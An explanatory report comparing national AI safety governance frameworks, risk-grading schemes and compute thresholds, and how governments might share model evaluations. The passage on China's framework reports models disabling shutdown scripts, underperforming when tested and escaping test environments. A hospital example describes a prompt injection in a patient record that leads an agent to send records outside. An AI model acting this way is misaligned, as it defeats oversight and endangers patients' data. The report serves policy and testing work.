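# National AI safety governance frameworks and shared evaluation protocols

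## What a national AI safety framework contains, and where testing enters

A national AI safety governance framework is a document in which a government sets out the risks it sees in artificial intelligence, often grades them by seriousness, and recommends who should do what about them. China's AI Safety Governance Framework is one example. Singapore has a framework for AI agents, which are systems that use tools and take many steps towards a goal with little supervision. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) notes that the risks this framework covers include erroneous or unauthorised actions. These frameworks are not usually binding. Their recommendations take effect through laws and technical standards, and governments will often need a test of a developer's AI model to know whether the developer has met them. Companies release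 frontier models, the most capable models of the day, in many countries at once, so several governments may want the same model tested for the same danger.

### Framework, law, standard, evaluation, audit

Unlike a framework, a law can be enforced. The European Union's AI Act, for example, places duties on companies that supply AI in the Union, and authorities can fine companies that don't comply.

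A technical standard is an agreed document that defines terms, requirements or methods precisely enough for different people to apply them in the same way. For example, *Conformity assessment* (2020), published by the international standards organisations ISO and IEC, defines the vocabulary of testing and certification for all kinds of goods and services. Most of the formal definitions below come from it. Following a standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

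An evaluation is a test that measures what an AI model or system can do, or how it behaves. For example, an evaluator might give a model a set of graduate-level science questions and count the right answers. This produces a score even if nobody has decided what score is good enough. An audit gathers evidence on whether an organisation, process or product meets stated requirements, so those requirements must exist first. If a developer has promised to test every new model for its usefulness to hackers before release, the auditor asks for the dates, the logs and the names of the people who approved the release, and may never question the model itself.

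Usage in the field is looser than this. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, defines an evaluation as a set of tasks presented to a model, and adds that others call this a "benchmark" and use "evaluation" for the whole testing activity. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has asked for public comment on what "testing", "evaluation", "validation" and "verification" should mean for AI.

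### From a risk category to a decision

A government worried that AI models could help criminals break into computer networks would go through six steps before acting on a particular model.

1. In its framework, the government names misuse for cyberattack as a risk category.
2. A legislature or a regulator turns the category into a duty: developers of frontier models must assess this risk before release.
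3. A standards body, or the drafters of an official code, lays down what an adequate assessment is.
4. An evaluator tests the model, following a protocol (the full set of procedures, from the choice of tasks to the scoring).
5. The evaluator writes a report on the methods, the results and their uncertainty.
6. An authority reads the report and decides whether to accept the release, ask for stronger safeguards or order more tests.

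The third step is the least familiar. For example, the safety chapter of the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires model evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science points out. Roughly, the result must follow from what the evaluators did, it must hold outside the test, and another team must be able to obtain it again. A developer could meet a bare duty to "assess cyber risk" with an afternoon of casual prompting, because that duty includes none of these requirements.

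ISO/IEC distinguish several operations within conformity assessment. Testing determines a characteristic of the thing under test. Review checks whether the evidence is suitable and sufficient. The decision is the conclusion about whether the evidence demonstrates that the requirements are met, and attestation is the issuing of a statement of that conclusion. An evaluator who reports that a model solved 40% of a set of hacking tasks has completed only the testing. Somebody else may have to decide whether 40% is too high, and even a favourable statement of conformity does not by itself provide a legal guarantee.

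The damage from a break in the chain depends on where it occurs. If nobody has worked out how the risk leads to harm, evaluators end up measuring whatever is easy to measure. A score on hacking puzzles, for example, then shows only how well a model solves those puzzles. Some evaluators guard against this with a "risk model", a theory of how the characteristic under test could lead to harm in the world. Members of the Network and people from industry discussed the practice in late 2025. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists it as an open question, partly because many evaluations do not try to measure risk.

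Where a framework imposes no duty, the developer chooses whether to test and what to publish. In 2023, Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, said voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability", as quoted in the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*.

The harm from a missing standard is harder to notice, because testing still goes ahead and produces numbers that look comparable but may not be. Government institutes found in their first joint test, in 2024, that small differences in method can affect the results. The Singapore AI Safety Institute says evaluators also often have no universal standard for what counts as a pass, and it suggests two substitutes. Evaluators can name failures that are unacceptable however well the system does otherwise, and retest until these are gone. Or they can compare the system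 with its own earlier version, with human performance or with similar systems. Both approaches are sensible but leave a good deal to the evaluator's judgement, so two countries could apply them to the same product and reach opposite conclusions.

A standard describes a safe product, but a government can't know whether any product meets it without testing. For this reason, NIST's *Conformity Assessment Basics* calls assessment a "vital link" between standards and products.

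Informed decisions and meaningful oversight depend on good reporting, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, but a full report on a dangerous capability could help someone misuse it. The Canadian approach, as the UK AI Security Institute summarises it in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), is to share aims and methods openly but withhold details such as biological or cyber test data. This is reasonable, though a foreign authority that receives only the open part may be unable to check the conclusion.

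Finally, a report may not reach anyone who has to act on it. France's national evaluation institute, INESIA, advises evaluators with limited resources to settle in advance which decision their work will inform, whom it is for, and which results would change the next step.

### Who does the assessing

The field of conformity assessment has long classified assessors by their relation to the thing they assess. In a first-party assessment, the provider is the assessor, as when a developer tests its own model. In a second-party assessment, the assessor has an interest as a user, as when a bank tries out a customer-service chatbot before buying it. In a third-party assessment, the assessor is independent of the provider and has no user interest.

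Under the ISO/IEC definitions, an outside firm that acts on a provider's behalf and under its control still performs a first-party assessment, so a developer does not obtain a third-party test simply by hiring an evaluator. If the developer pays the evaluator, grants it access to the model and has a say over publication, whether it also controls the evaluator depends on the contract. ISO/IEC list consumer-protection regulators among the examples of second parties because they represent users' interests, while NIST treats government as a fourth kind of assessor with a "unique role" where regulation is involved. AI policy documents tend to be less strict and use "third party" for an evaluator that is neither the developer nor a customer. This report does the same for convenience, but the label alone does not prove that an evaluator is independent.

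Independence, which is freedom from another organisation's control or authority, differs from impartiality, which is objectivity about the outcome. A developer's own safety team may be objective even though it answers to the company, and an outside body that nobody controls may want a model to fail.

An accreditation body examines a testing laboratory, rather than a product, and attests that the laboratory is competent, impartial and consistent in specific kinds of work. Accreditation for checking whether chatbots leak personal data, for example, would not show that a laboratory can assess biological weapons risks. The accreditation body's own authority may come from government, from contracts or merely from acceptance in the market. Accreditation appeals to regulators because it lets them rely on laboratories they have never visited. Under mutual recognition, authorities in different countries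 agree to accept test results or certificates issued under one another's rules.

### Testing a model and testing a system

An AI system is a product that a company builds around an AI model, with its own data sources, filters, tools and instructions. The Singapore AI Safety Institute illustrates the difference with the tendency of language models to make things up. A general-purpose model may invent a historical fact, while a customer-service chatbot built on that model may invent a refund policy. If the chatbot can also take actions, it may pay out the wrong refund or report a payment that it never made.

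A good score for the model therefore does not show that the system is safe. The model may do well on public question sets and still fail once a company connects it to internal records and real customers. Conversely, a filter in the finished product may block something dangerous that the model alone would have supplied. A regulator of hospitals or banks will want to know about the system, while one concerned with chemical weapons will mostly want to know about the model, because the same capability underlies every product built on it.

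Research has concentrated on testing models rather than the systems built on them. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes a pilot to help close this gap, which matched 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms, from Singapore and eight other places. Members of the Network agree that evaluators should test systems, but early in 2026 they had no settled way to do it, and in July the Singapore institute still listed comparison across deployments as an unsolved problem. Two governments can examine an identical model, but a hospital assistant in Nairobi and one in Toronto may share a model and little else, so governments are likely to find it easier to rely on each other's test results for models than for systems.

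### How governments came to test models

At the close of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 2 November 2023, the British prime minister Rishi Sunak said that until then only the companies developing new models had tested them for safety. "We shouldn't rely on them to mark their own homework," he added, according to the UK government. The summit produced a statement on testing, which the UK government published as *Safety Testing* (2023). The participants listed were the European Union, ten countries that did not include China, and ten companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

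The statement left developers responsible for devising and conducting safety tests. Governments recognised an "increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken" on frontier models developed in their own countries, both before and after deployment. They planned to share the outcomes, where they could do so safely, with countries where the model would be used, and to develop shared standards "in due course". The statement set no deadlines or penalties. It also left room for duplicate testing, because every government remained responsible for protecting its own citizens from models deployed on its territory. A government that cannot see the home country's results, or does not believe them, still has grounds to test the model again.

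Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit to have an evaluation process ready for the next generation of models. The United States announced its own institute at the same time, and other countries followed, as TIME reported. (The British body is now the AI Security Institute and the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.) US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo announced a network linking these institutes at a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) records that the network's last founding place went to Kenya, although Italy and Germany had signed the founding statement and looked like potential members.

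The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, with the United States as first chair. The Network's *Mission statement* (2024) describes the members as technical organisations, and the Network has no regulatory powers. The U.S. Department of Commerce said that the Network would help members harmonise their approaches and "minimize duplication of resources", and listed common ways of interpreting test results among the Network's priorities.

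After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the Network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology announced the change in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, with the United Kingdom as coordinator and the same ten members. The mandate also narrowed, fromreaching a common understanding of safety risks and the measures against them, as the members had wanted in 2024, to working on how to measure what advanced AI can do. The members published their first best-practice document, for third-party evaluators, in July 2026.

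Governments have continued to make agreements outside the Network. Britain and Canada renewed a partnership in October 2026 and will explore coordinated evaluations under it, according to the UK Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). The signatories of November's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), posted by the Government of the Netherlands, hold that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the governments and seven companies behind the Paris call support independent assessments and a public directory of non-sensitive results. However, the French presidency's communiqué gave no timetable or sanctions, and Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models.

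Three years of such statements have not settled whether one test can serve several authorities or who can be trusted to run it. To share a test, the authorities would have to want the same thing measured, on the same version of the model, by a protocol they all accept, and each would need the legal freedom to rely on a report it did not commission. The developer knows the model best but has the most to lose from a bad result. A private evaluator needs the developer's cooperation to access an unreleased model. A government institute answers to a government with its own aims. On the day it launched the Network, for example, the U.S. Department of Commerce also announced a taskforce to test AI models for national security risks, and gave American leadership in AI as one of the taskforce's purposes. An authority in another country would have to weigh that purpose before accepting the taskforce's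 results in place of its own.

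## How frameworks sort and grade risks

How a government sorts risks largely determines what it wants tested. China's framework groups them by where they arise: in the technology, in its use, or in its effects on society. The European Union and South Korea first consider what a system is for, so software that sorts job applications faces stricter rules than software that sorts holiday photos. Some newer rules are based instead on how capable a model is, usually starting with the amount of computation used to train it. The EU has added capability-based rules to its use-based ones, while California and New York have adopted only the capability-based kind.

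Frameworks sort risks so that evaluators know what kind of harm to look for, and grade them to set how much testing and protection the developer or user must provide. Two countries with the same list of risks can still grade the same product differently.

### By origin: China's framework

TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, released the third version of its framework on 14 September 2026 under the guidance of the country's internet regulator, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) sorts risks into three classes. Inherent risks come from defects in models, algorithms, data and computing facilities. Application risks arise when people use the technology, whether carelessly or with bad intent. Derivative risks are the effects of AI on social structures, the environment, culture and ethics, and they include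 AI escaping human control.

The inherent class has seventeen entries. The model entries cover hallucination (fluent but invented output), attacks that insert malicious instructions, behaviour that departs from what the developer intended, and unreliable safety mechanisms. TC260 points out that outsiders can hardly audit the safeguards of a closed model, while users can strip them from an open one, and its developer can't repair every copy. The algorithm entries cover opacity, bias and fragility under changed or hostile conditions. The data entries range from poisoned training sets to leaks of personal information, and the remaining three concern computing power, software components and supply chains.

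Agents and embodied AI (robots, vehicles and other machines under AI control) now have their own headings among the application risks, which OhmyNews, a South Korean online newspaper, considers the biggest structural change in this version. The agent risks include excessive permissions, stolen credentials, misunderstood tasks, interference by attackers during planning, falsified tool results and tampering with stored memory. The four entries for embodied AI are perception, physical action, contact with people, and group coordination, where one faulty warehouse robot could disrupt a whole fleet. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), explains the change by saying that people used to project information from the real world into cyberspace, whereas agents' actions in cyberspace now affect the real world.

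Sorting risks by origin is awkward when one event has several origins. A single escaped agent, for example, could illustrate inherent, application and derivative risks in TC260's framework. The inherent risks include a box on unexpected autonomous behaviour, which cites industry reports of models that disabled the script meant to shut them down, lowered their performance when they noticed a test, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores. The application risks include, under cybersecurity, an agent that attacks a network on its own initiative in pursuit of a legitimate goal. The derivative risks include AI slipping out of human control altogether.

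Sorting risks by model, agent and society helps engineers because each category suggests a different remedy: better training for the model, tighter permissions for the agent, and emergency arrangements for society. The categories also suggest different tests. Evaluators can check whether a model resists shutdown and whether an agent can leave its sandbox (the sealed environment in which it runs), but no one has a test for whether a society is losing control of its AI systems.

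TC260 lists among AI's inherent risks the danger that certain countries will use technological monopolies and export controls to cut off supplies of chips, software, tools and services, though this has little to do with any defect in AI. OhmyNews calls this the clause most worth attention. It concludes that the United States sees the danger as technology escaping human control, while China sees it as technology escaping the order of state and society, with American controls as one cause of that danger. The article also notes entries on ideological security, cognitive warfare, cultural diversity and limits on carbon emissions, which have no counterpart in American documents.

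That contrast is overstated. In The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore, says that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ over "how risks are framed and prioritised". The entries on cyberattack and runaway agents support his view. A shared test is easiest to imagine for these two risks, whereas no foreign laboratory will test a chatbot for its effect on Chinese ideological security.

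A remark by a Chinese official may matter more for shared testing than anything in the framework's list. On 1 September 2026, Wang Lihong of the Cyberspace Administration of China described five challenges to AI security, the last of which was "technological hegemony". She said this included export controls and misleading test reports that some countries produce to discredit other countries' models, according to Global Times' *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack*. A regulator who sees foreign evaluations this way will want strong evidence before relying on one.

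### What changed between the three versions

Version 1.0, from September 2024, had only two classes of risk, inherent and application, as the text in SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) shows. (SESEC is a European project that monitors Chinese standards.) It treated effects on society as a kind of application risk. A table in DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024) lists the prospect of uncontrollable AI among the ethical risks, along with discrimination and challenges to the traditional social order. The inclusion of these societal risks may be why Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* mistakenly says the first version had a derivative class.

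Version 2.0 followed in September 2025, put these effects in their own class and added a grading system. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) count nearly thirty risks in it and find much expanded coverage of open-source models, jobs and other social effects, and catastrophic risks. The drafters now wrote that extremists might gain knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons through AI, and proposed keeping sensitive material on such weapons out of training data. They also suggested circuit breakers and a one-click stop to guard against loss of control. They offered less on open-source risks, calling only for better assessment of how flaws spread from a base model to models built on it, a remedy Sheehan and Singer call "unsatisfying".

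The second version also reorganized the safety advice. The first had addressed developers, providers and users separately, while the second followed the stages of a system's life, from research to daily operation, as SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* explains. Version 3.0 keeps this arrangement and adds an appendix on managing the risks of agents. Under that appendix, OhmyNews reports, each agent gets an identity and only the permissions it needs, a person approves its high-risk operations, and the operator withdraws its credentials when it is retired. The newspaper aptly compares this to personnel management. These measures are easier to test than a general instruction to "ensure that AI remains controllable", because an evaluator can, for example, check whether a retired agent's credentials still work.

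### By use: the European Union and South Korea

The EU's AI Act sorts systems mainly by purpose. DLA Piper describes four levels: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal.

Article 5 of the Act bans the unacceptable uses, which include social scoring and scraping facial images from the internet to build recognition databases. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, for which EU law already requires an outside assessment, as it does for many medical devices. It can also be high-risk because its purpose appears in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses in eight areas, including education, employment, policing and access to essential services. "Limited risk" is shorthand for systems subject to the transparency duties in Article 50, under which providers must tell people that they are talking to a machine and must mark synthetic content. All other systems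 are minimal risk, and the Act adds almost no duties for them.

The EU AI Act's risk levels are usually drawn as a pyramid, but they overlap. A chatbot that decides who gets a state benefit is subject to both high-risk and transparency duties. Article 6 also lets a provider argue that a system listed in Annex III is not high-risk, for example because it only does a narrow clerical task. This exception never applies if the system profiles people.

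South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, names ten areas in which AI may count as "high-impact", including energy, healthcare, nuclear power, hiring, lending, transport and education. A system in one of these areas qualifies only if it also has a significant effect on people's lives, safety or basic rights. A company in doubt can ask the science ministry for a ruling. OhmyNews reports that the ministry had received only about ten such requests by the autumn of 2026 and was revising its guideline, aiming for January 2027. So few requests could mean that companies find the boundaries clear or that most have not checked whether their systems qualify, though the revision makes the first explanation a little less likely.

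Sorting AI systems by use helps evaluators define failure. For hiring software, they can count the qualified applicants it rejects and compare the rates for men and women. This is harder for general-purpose systems, which have no single use. OhmyNews argues that a law organized by area of use can't regulate AI that moves between areas, as an agent may do several times in an afternoon. Article 25 of the EU's AI Act partly addresses this problem. Under it, a company that gives a general-purpose tool a high-risk purpose legally becomes its provider and takes on a provider's duties. This works when somebody decides on the new purpose, but less well when the use arises without such a decision, as when a nurse asks the AI office assistant which patient to see first.

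### By capability: systemic risk and frontier models

The EU's second set of rules applies to general-purpose models, whatever people build with them. The Act classifies a model as having "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because nobody can observe a model's capabilities directly, under Article 51 a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 elementary calculations, known as floating-point operations (FLOP).

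A developer can estimate the figure on the back of an envelope. For the usual kind of language model,

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the fragments of words from which it learns. The factor of six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to adjust the model afterwards. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens thus needs about 3.6 × 10^25 operations and exceeds the threshold. With 70 billion parameters and the same data, the total is about 6.3 × 10^24, and the presumption does not apply.

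The final text of the EU's *Code of Practice* (2025) names four systemic risks that developers must always examine:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model;
- cyber offence, meaning help with large or sophisticated attacks on computer systems;
- harmful manipulation of many people, or of those who take important decisions.

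Developers set their own tiers for each risk. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has drafted a sample framework to show how a company might do this. For each risk, the framework defines tiers by what the model can do, lists the protections for each tier, and estimates when the company's models may reach the higher ones. The company runs either a light or a full evaluation at certain points in development. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it adds protections and reassesses the risk.

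These tiers are a much better measure of danger than a count of operations, but they differ from company to company. One developer might set its upper tier for cyber offence at finding a new flaw in widely used software, while another might set it at completing an entire attack unaided. A government comparing the two companies would first have to compare their definitions.

American states use different thresholds. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. The total includes later fine-tuning and other material modifications as well as the original training run. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together have annual revenue above 500 million dollars. Every frontier developer must publish some information about its models and report serious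 incidents, but only large ones must publish a full framework for managing catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, uses the same compute and revenue thresholds.

The second threshold, revenue, indicates whether a company can afford a safety department, so it is best understood as a decision about who should bear that cost. It does not measure danger, because a young company with rich investors and few customers can train the same model as an established rival. California's definition of catastrophe is narrow, requiring more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident.

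ITHome's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* summarises a purely relative scale that the Chinese company DeepSeek has tried. A model at the lowest of three levels is weaker than the best open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), and DeepSeek may release it openly. A model at the middle level equals or beats the best open-weight model but falls short of the world frontier. It needs strict protections, explicit approval and an analysis of red lines. If DeepSeek wants to publish the weights, it must also test the model with the guardrails off. A model at the highest level has reached the world frontier, and its weights stay private unless DeepSeek can show an ample margin of safety.

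A relative scale measures how much risk a release would add to what already exists. If equally capable models are already free to download, publishing another adds little. A model at the frontier this year will therefore be rated at the lowest level once stronger open models appear, although it will be just as able to help a criminal. If every developer used such a scale, each could cite the others' releases to justify its own, and the permitted level of danger would rise without anyone deciding that it should.

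### NIST's framework: tasks in place of tiers

The best-known American framework, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, has no risk tiers. NIST published it in January 2023 as voluntary guidance for any organisation that builds or uses AI, and divided risk management into four functions. "Govern" means assigning responsibility and setting policies. "Map" means working out what the system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. "Measure" means testing and tracking those risks, and "manage" means deciding which to treat and how. NIST deliberately left the tolerable level of risk to the organisation and any laws that apply to it.

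A companion document from July 2024, the Generative AI Profile, applies these functions to systems that produce content such as text and images. It lists twelve risks, including help with weapons, invented facts, privacy, bias, environmental damage and the misuse of other people's creative work, and suggests actions for them. The list mixes all the ways of sorting risks. Weapons knowledge is classed by what the model can do, over-reliance by the setting in which people use it, and faults in purchased components by their origin. This mixing does little harm because nothing in the profile depends on how a risk is classified.

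In shared testing, two organisations can follow NIST's approach and still get different results. A bank and a clinic can both apply it faithfully to the same chatbot, measure different things, and reach opposite decisions.

### How a risk gets its grade

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos et al., 2025) defines tiers as categories of expected harm that set in advance the protections each level requires. Setting them in advance matters because a company that decides what a bad result means only after seeing it, with a launch date approaching, has a strong incentive to play it down.

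Expected harm is the probability of an event multiplied by the damage it would do. A one-in-a-hundred chance of an accident that kills 100 people gives an expected loss of one life, as does a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster that kills a million. Most governments would treat the two very differently, because a country can recover from the accident but perhaps not from the disaster, and because nobody can estimate a probability of one in a million for a kind of event that has never happened. Graders therefore use features they can observe and hope these correspond to expected harm.

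The Chinese framework uses three such features: the scenario in which people apply the system, its level of intelligence, and the scale of its use. Version 1.0 already proposed classifying AI systems by features, functions and scenarios, as LexisNexis' *Update to China's AI framework* notes, but gave no levels of risk. Version 2.0 named five, which SESEC translates as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. OhmyNews also reports five levels in version 3.0, with detailed rules to follow for each industry.

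Sheehan and Singer found the grading system of version 2.0 "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic", and its drafters expected each sector's regulators to adapt it. The resulting grade can depend heavily on how regulators combine the scores. Suppose a regulator scores each feature from one to five, and a system gets four for its scenario, five for intelligence and one for scale. The average is 3.3, which would make the risk "considerable", but going by the highest score would make it "extremely serious". Averaging avoids treating a clever experiment in one laboratory like a national power grid, while using the highest score ensures that a grave danger isn't overlooked because the system has few users.

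Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider the existing schemes fragmented. In *Risk Analysis and Response Strategies of Large Language Models for Security Governance*, they propose a finer method adapted from DREAD, a computer security scheme. DREAD scores a threat on the damage it would do, how easily an attacker could repeat it, how easily an attacker could carry it out, how many people it would affect, and how easily an attacker could discover the weakness. They apply their version to real incidents, with AI and human experts working together, and map the risks as high, medium or low. This at least forces graders to give reasons, but it suits attacks better than slow social harms such as unemployment, which don't depend on someone discovering a weakness.

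Taiwan's *人工智慧風險分類框架* (2026), from the Ministry of Digital Affairs, sets out a common procedure for identifying, assessing and responding to risks. The authority for each sector then writes its own rules.

### One hospital agent under every scheme

A hypothetical software company builds an agent on a general-purpose model and sells it to hospitals. The agent reads patient records, drafts discharge letters and books follow-up appointments. Training the model took 5 × 10^25 operations, and the model's developer earns two billion dollars a year. At first one hospital uses the agent, and later that hospital also has it rank the patients waiting in the emergency department.

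| Scheme | What decides the grade | Grade of the agent | Tests that follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's framework 3.0 | Scenario, intelligence and scale | Likely in the middle or above, and higher as more hospitals buy it | Attempts to exceed its permissions, hijack it through text in a record, or corrupt its tools and memory |
| EU rules for systems | Purpose | Letters and bookings: transparency duties at most. Emergency ranking: high-risk | For the ranking: accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and human oversight |
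| EU rules for models | Capability, which the law presumes from compute | Systemic risk | Weapons, cyber offence, loss of control and manipulation |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Area, and effect on life, safety or rights | High-impact for the ranking, doubtful for the letters | Checks on risk management, explanations and human supervision |
| California and New York | Compute and revenue | Outside the frontier rules | None |
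| NIST's framework | Nothing, since it has no tiers | None | Whatever the hospital selects, probably for invented facts, privacy and security |

The EU grades an AI model separately from the system built on it, and the two grades are unrelated. Tests of the model check whether it can help with nerve agents, regardless of who the customer is. The system's grade depends on how it is used. If a hospital starts using an AI agent to triage emergency patients, the agent's grade changes that day because Annex III covers such triage, even though the model, records and permissions are the same as before. If the seller intended the agent only for paperwork, the hospital may also have become its legal provider.

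In South Korea, the agent works in healthcare from the first day, so its classification depends only on whether an error in a letter could significantly affect the patient. The same agent writes letters that might give the wrong dose of a blood thinner, which plainly could, or misspell a street name, which could not. A company should ask the ministry for a ruling in a case like this.

China's criteria are the only ones in the table that depend on how many hospitals use the agent. Scale is worth including because an error in how the agent handles allergies harms patients at every hospital that uses it. A doctor who moves between these hospitals will also see the same error everywhere and may take it for normal practice. The EU considers a model's reach when it judges systemic risk, but it does not raise a triage system's tier when many hospitals buy it.

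The agent falls outside California's and New York's rules because its model was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. If training had used four times as many, the developer would have come under their rules for large companies, but not because of the risk to patients. A mistaken prescription that kills one person falls far short of the 50 casualties that those rules treat as a catastrophe.

Frameworks that grade risks differently can still share some tests. For example, an attacker might hide an instruction in a patient's record, such as a scanned referral letter, telling the agent to send other records to an outside address. Testing for this addresses a concern in both China's framework and the EU's cybersecurity requirement for high-risk systems, and a hospital following NIST would very likely want the test too. One protocol could serve all three, though Chinese and European health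 regulators might still disagree on whether two successful attacks in a hundred are too many.

### Is compute a good enough proxy?

The number of operations used to train a model is only loosely related to how dangerous it is. For example, DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to the company's technical report. By the formula above, that comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. This is a third of the EU threshold, yet in DeepSeek's own tests V3 performed about as well as the leading closed models of the time. Developers can also train a small model on the output of a large one, which passes on much of the large model's ability at a fraction of the cost. The count also leaves out what a model gains after training when it is given tools or more time to work on each problem.

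A fixed threshold also becomes outdated as technology changes. Better methods make dangerous abilities available below it, while growing budgets push ordinary models above it, so the authority spends time on products that raise no concern. For the hospital agent, most of the risk to patients comes from what the system is allowed to read and do, so a modest model with permission to change prescriptions could hurt more people than a far more capable one without it.

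The argument for using training compute is that it can be estimated before a model exists. A developer settles the size of the model and the amount of data before training begins, so an authority can know months ahead that a large model is coming and have evaluators ready. Capability tests can't start until there is a model to test, and their results depend on the evaluator's skill in drawing out what it can do. TC260 itself reports that some models hid their abilities when they recognised a test. A model can't change how much compute was used to train it. Its developer could misreport the amount, but electricity bills and chip rental records would make a large lie difficult. High thresholds also exempt universities and small companies, which couldn't afford such large training runs.

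Training compute is a poor way to grade risk, because there is no reason to think that a model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP is twice as dangerous as one trained with 2 × 10^25. It is still a serviceable way to decide which models to examine first, and the EU uses it this way. A provider can try to show that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute used to train it. The European Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute on other grounds, such as its benchmark results or the number of businesses that use it, so it could have designated a model like V3.

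California's law has no such second route. However capable a model is, it stays outside the frontier rules until its training exceeds 10^26 operations or the legislature changes the definition, which a state agency must review each year. Under this simpler rule, companies know exactly whether a model is covered, but the rule depends much more on the threshold being right.

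## How a framework becomes binding

Nobody has to act on a high risk grade until a government turns it into a rule and gives somebody the power to punish violations. Governments have done this in different ways. China starts with a framework that has no legal force and draws standards and regulations from it. The European Union passed its statute first and then had experts write a voluntary code on how to comply. In the United States, the White House has collected promises from companies, while California and New York have passed laws. South Korea has a statute with very small fines. Australia has announced a statute but has not yet drafted it.

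### China: a framework that feeds standards

China's AI Safety Governance Framework matters because of who writes it, although no authority can fine a company for ignoring it. Sheehan and Singer point out that the drafters of version 2.0 worked under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's most powerful internet regulator, and that Alibaba and Huawei were among the contributors. TC260, the committee that published the framework, also writes many of China's technical standards for AI, so it can recommend a measure in the framework and start drafting a standard for it the next year.

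Four months after version 1.0 of China's framework appeared in September 2024, TC260 had drafted a list of the standards needed to carry it out. Ten days after version 2.0 appeared, the committee invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn its framework into binding rules much faster than the United States will with NIST's.

Most Chinese national standards are only recommendations, but mandatory ones have the force of law because the Standardization Law bans selling products or providing services that don't meet them. Since September 2025, for example, a mandatory standard has governed how online services label AI-generated text, images, sound and video. It took effect within a year of the first framework, but the framework can't be the only reason for it, since the CAC published its draft labelling rules in the same month the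 framework came out.

China's strictest requirement predates the framework. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since 15 August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the CAC before it offers the public a service that could sway public opinion or mobilise people. This is formally a registration, but it works much like a licence because officials examine the company's test results, try out the model themselves and can delay the launch. The CAC had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025.

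The Interim Measures set no fines of their own. Officials punish violations under other laws, such as the personal data law, which allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover. Where no other law applies, they can warn the company, order it to correct the fault and, in serious cases, suspend the service. Companies probably worry more about the power to delay a product than about these penalties. The Standard reports that Chinese companies held back their chatbots for months in 2023 while the CAC finished the rules, and released several major products once the rules took effect.

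These rules cover only some of the risks the framework lists. Sheehan and Singer note that control over politically sensitive content has driven most of China's binding AI regulation, while privacy, discrimination and jobs have played a smaller part. The framework includes loss of control and help with biological weapons, but no binding rule focuses mainly on either. The Interim Measures also exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China. If an agent escaped during an internal test, it would cause damage before the company had any duty to file.

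China has started to deal with agents separately. In May 2026 the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry jointly issued a policy naming "operational loss of control" as a risk. According to The Standard, developers must get better at detecting an agent's improper behaviour, intervening, blocking it and recovering from it. Users should know what an agent has decided on its own and keep the final say. The article mentions no penalties, and Chinese policies of this kind usually leave those to later rules.

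A mandatory national standard on agent safety could supply them. Brian Tse of Concordia AI told Reuters that it would be the first of its kind in the world, but in mid-September 2026 China had only begun to draft it. A Chinese mandatory standard normally goes through public comment, technical review and approval, and companies then get time to adapt. The agent standard will not be binding until those steps are complete, and its drafters have not yet decided whether it will cover agents that a company runs only in-house.

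### The European Union: a statute, with a code to help

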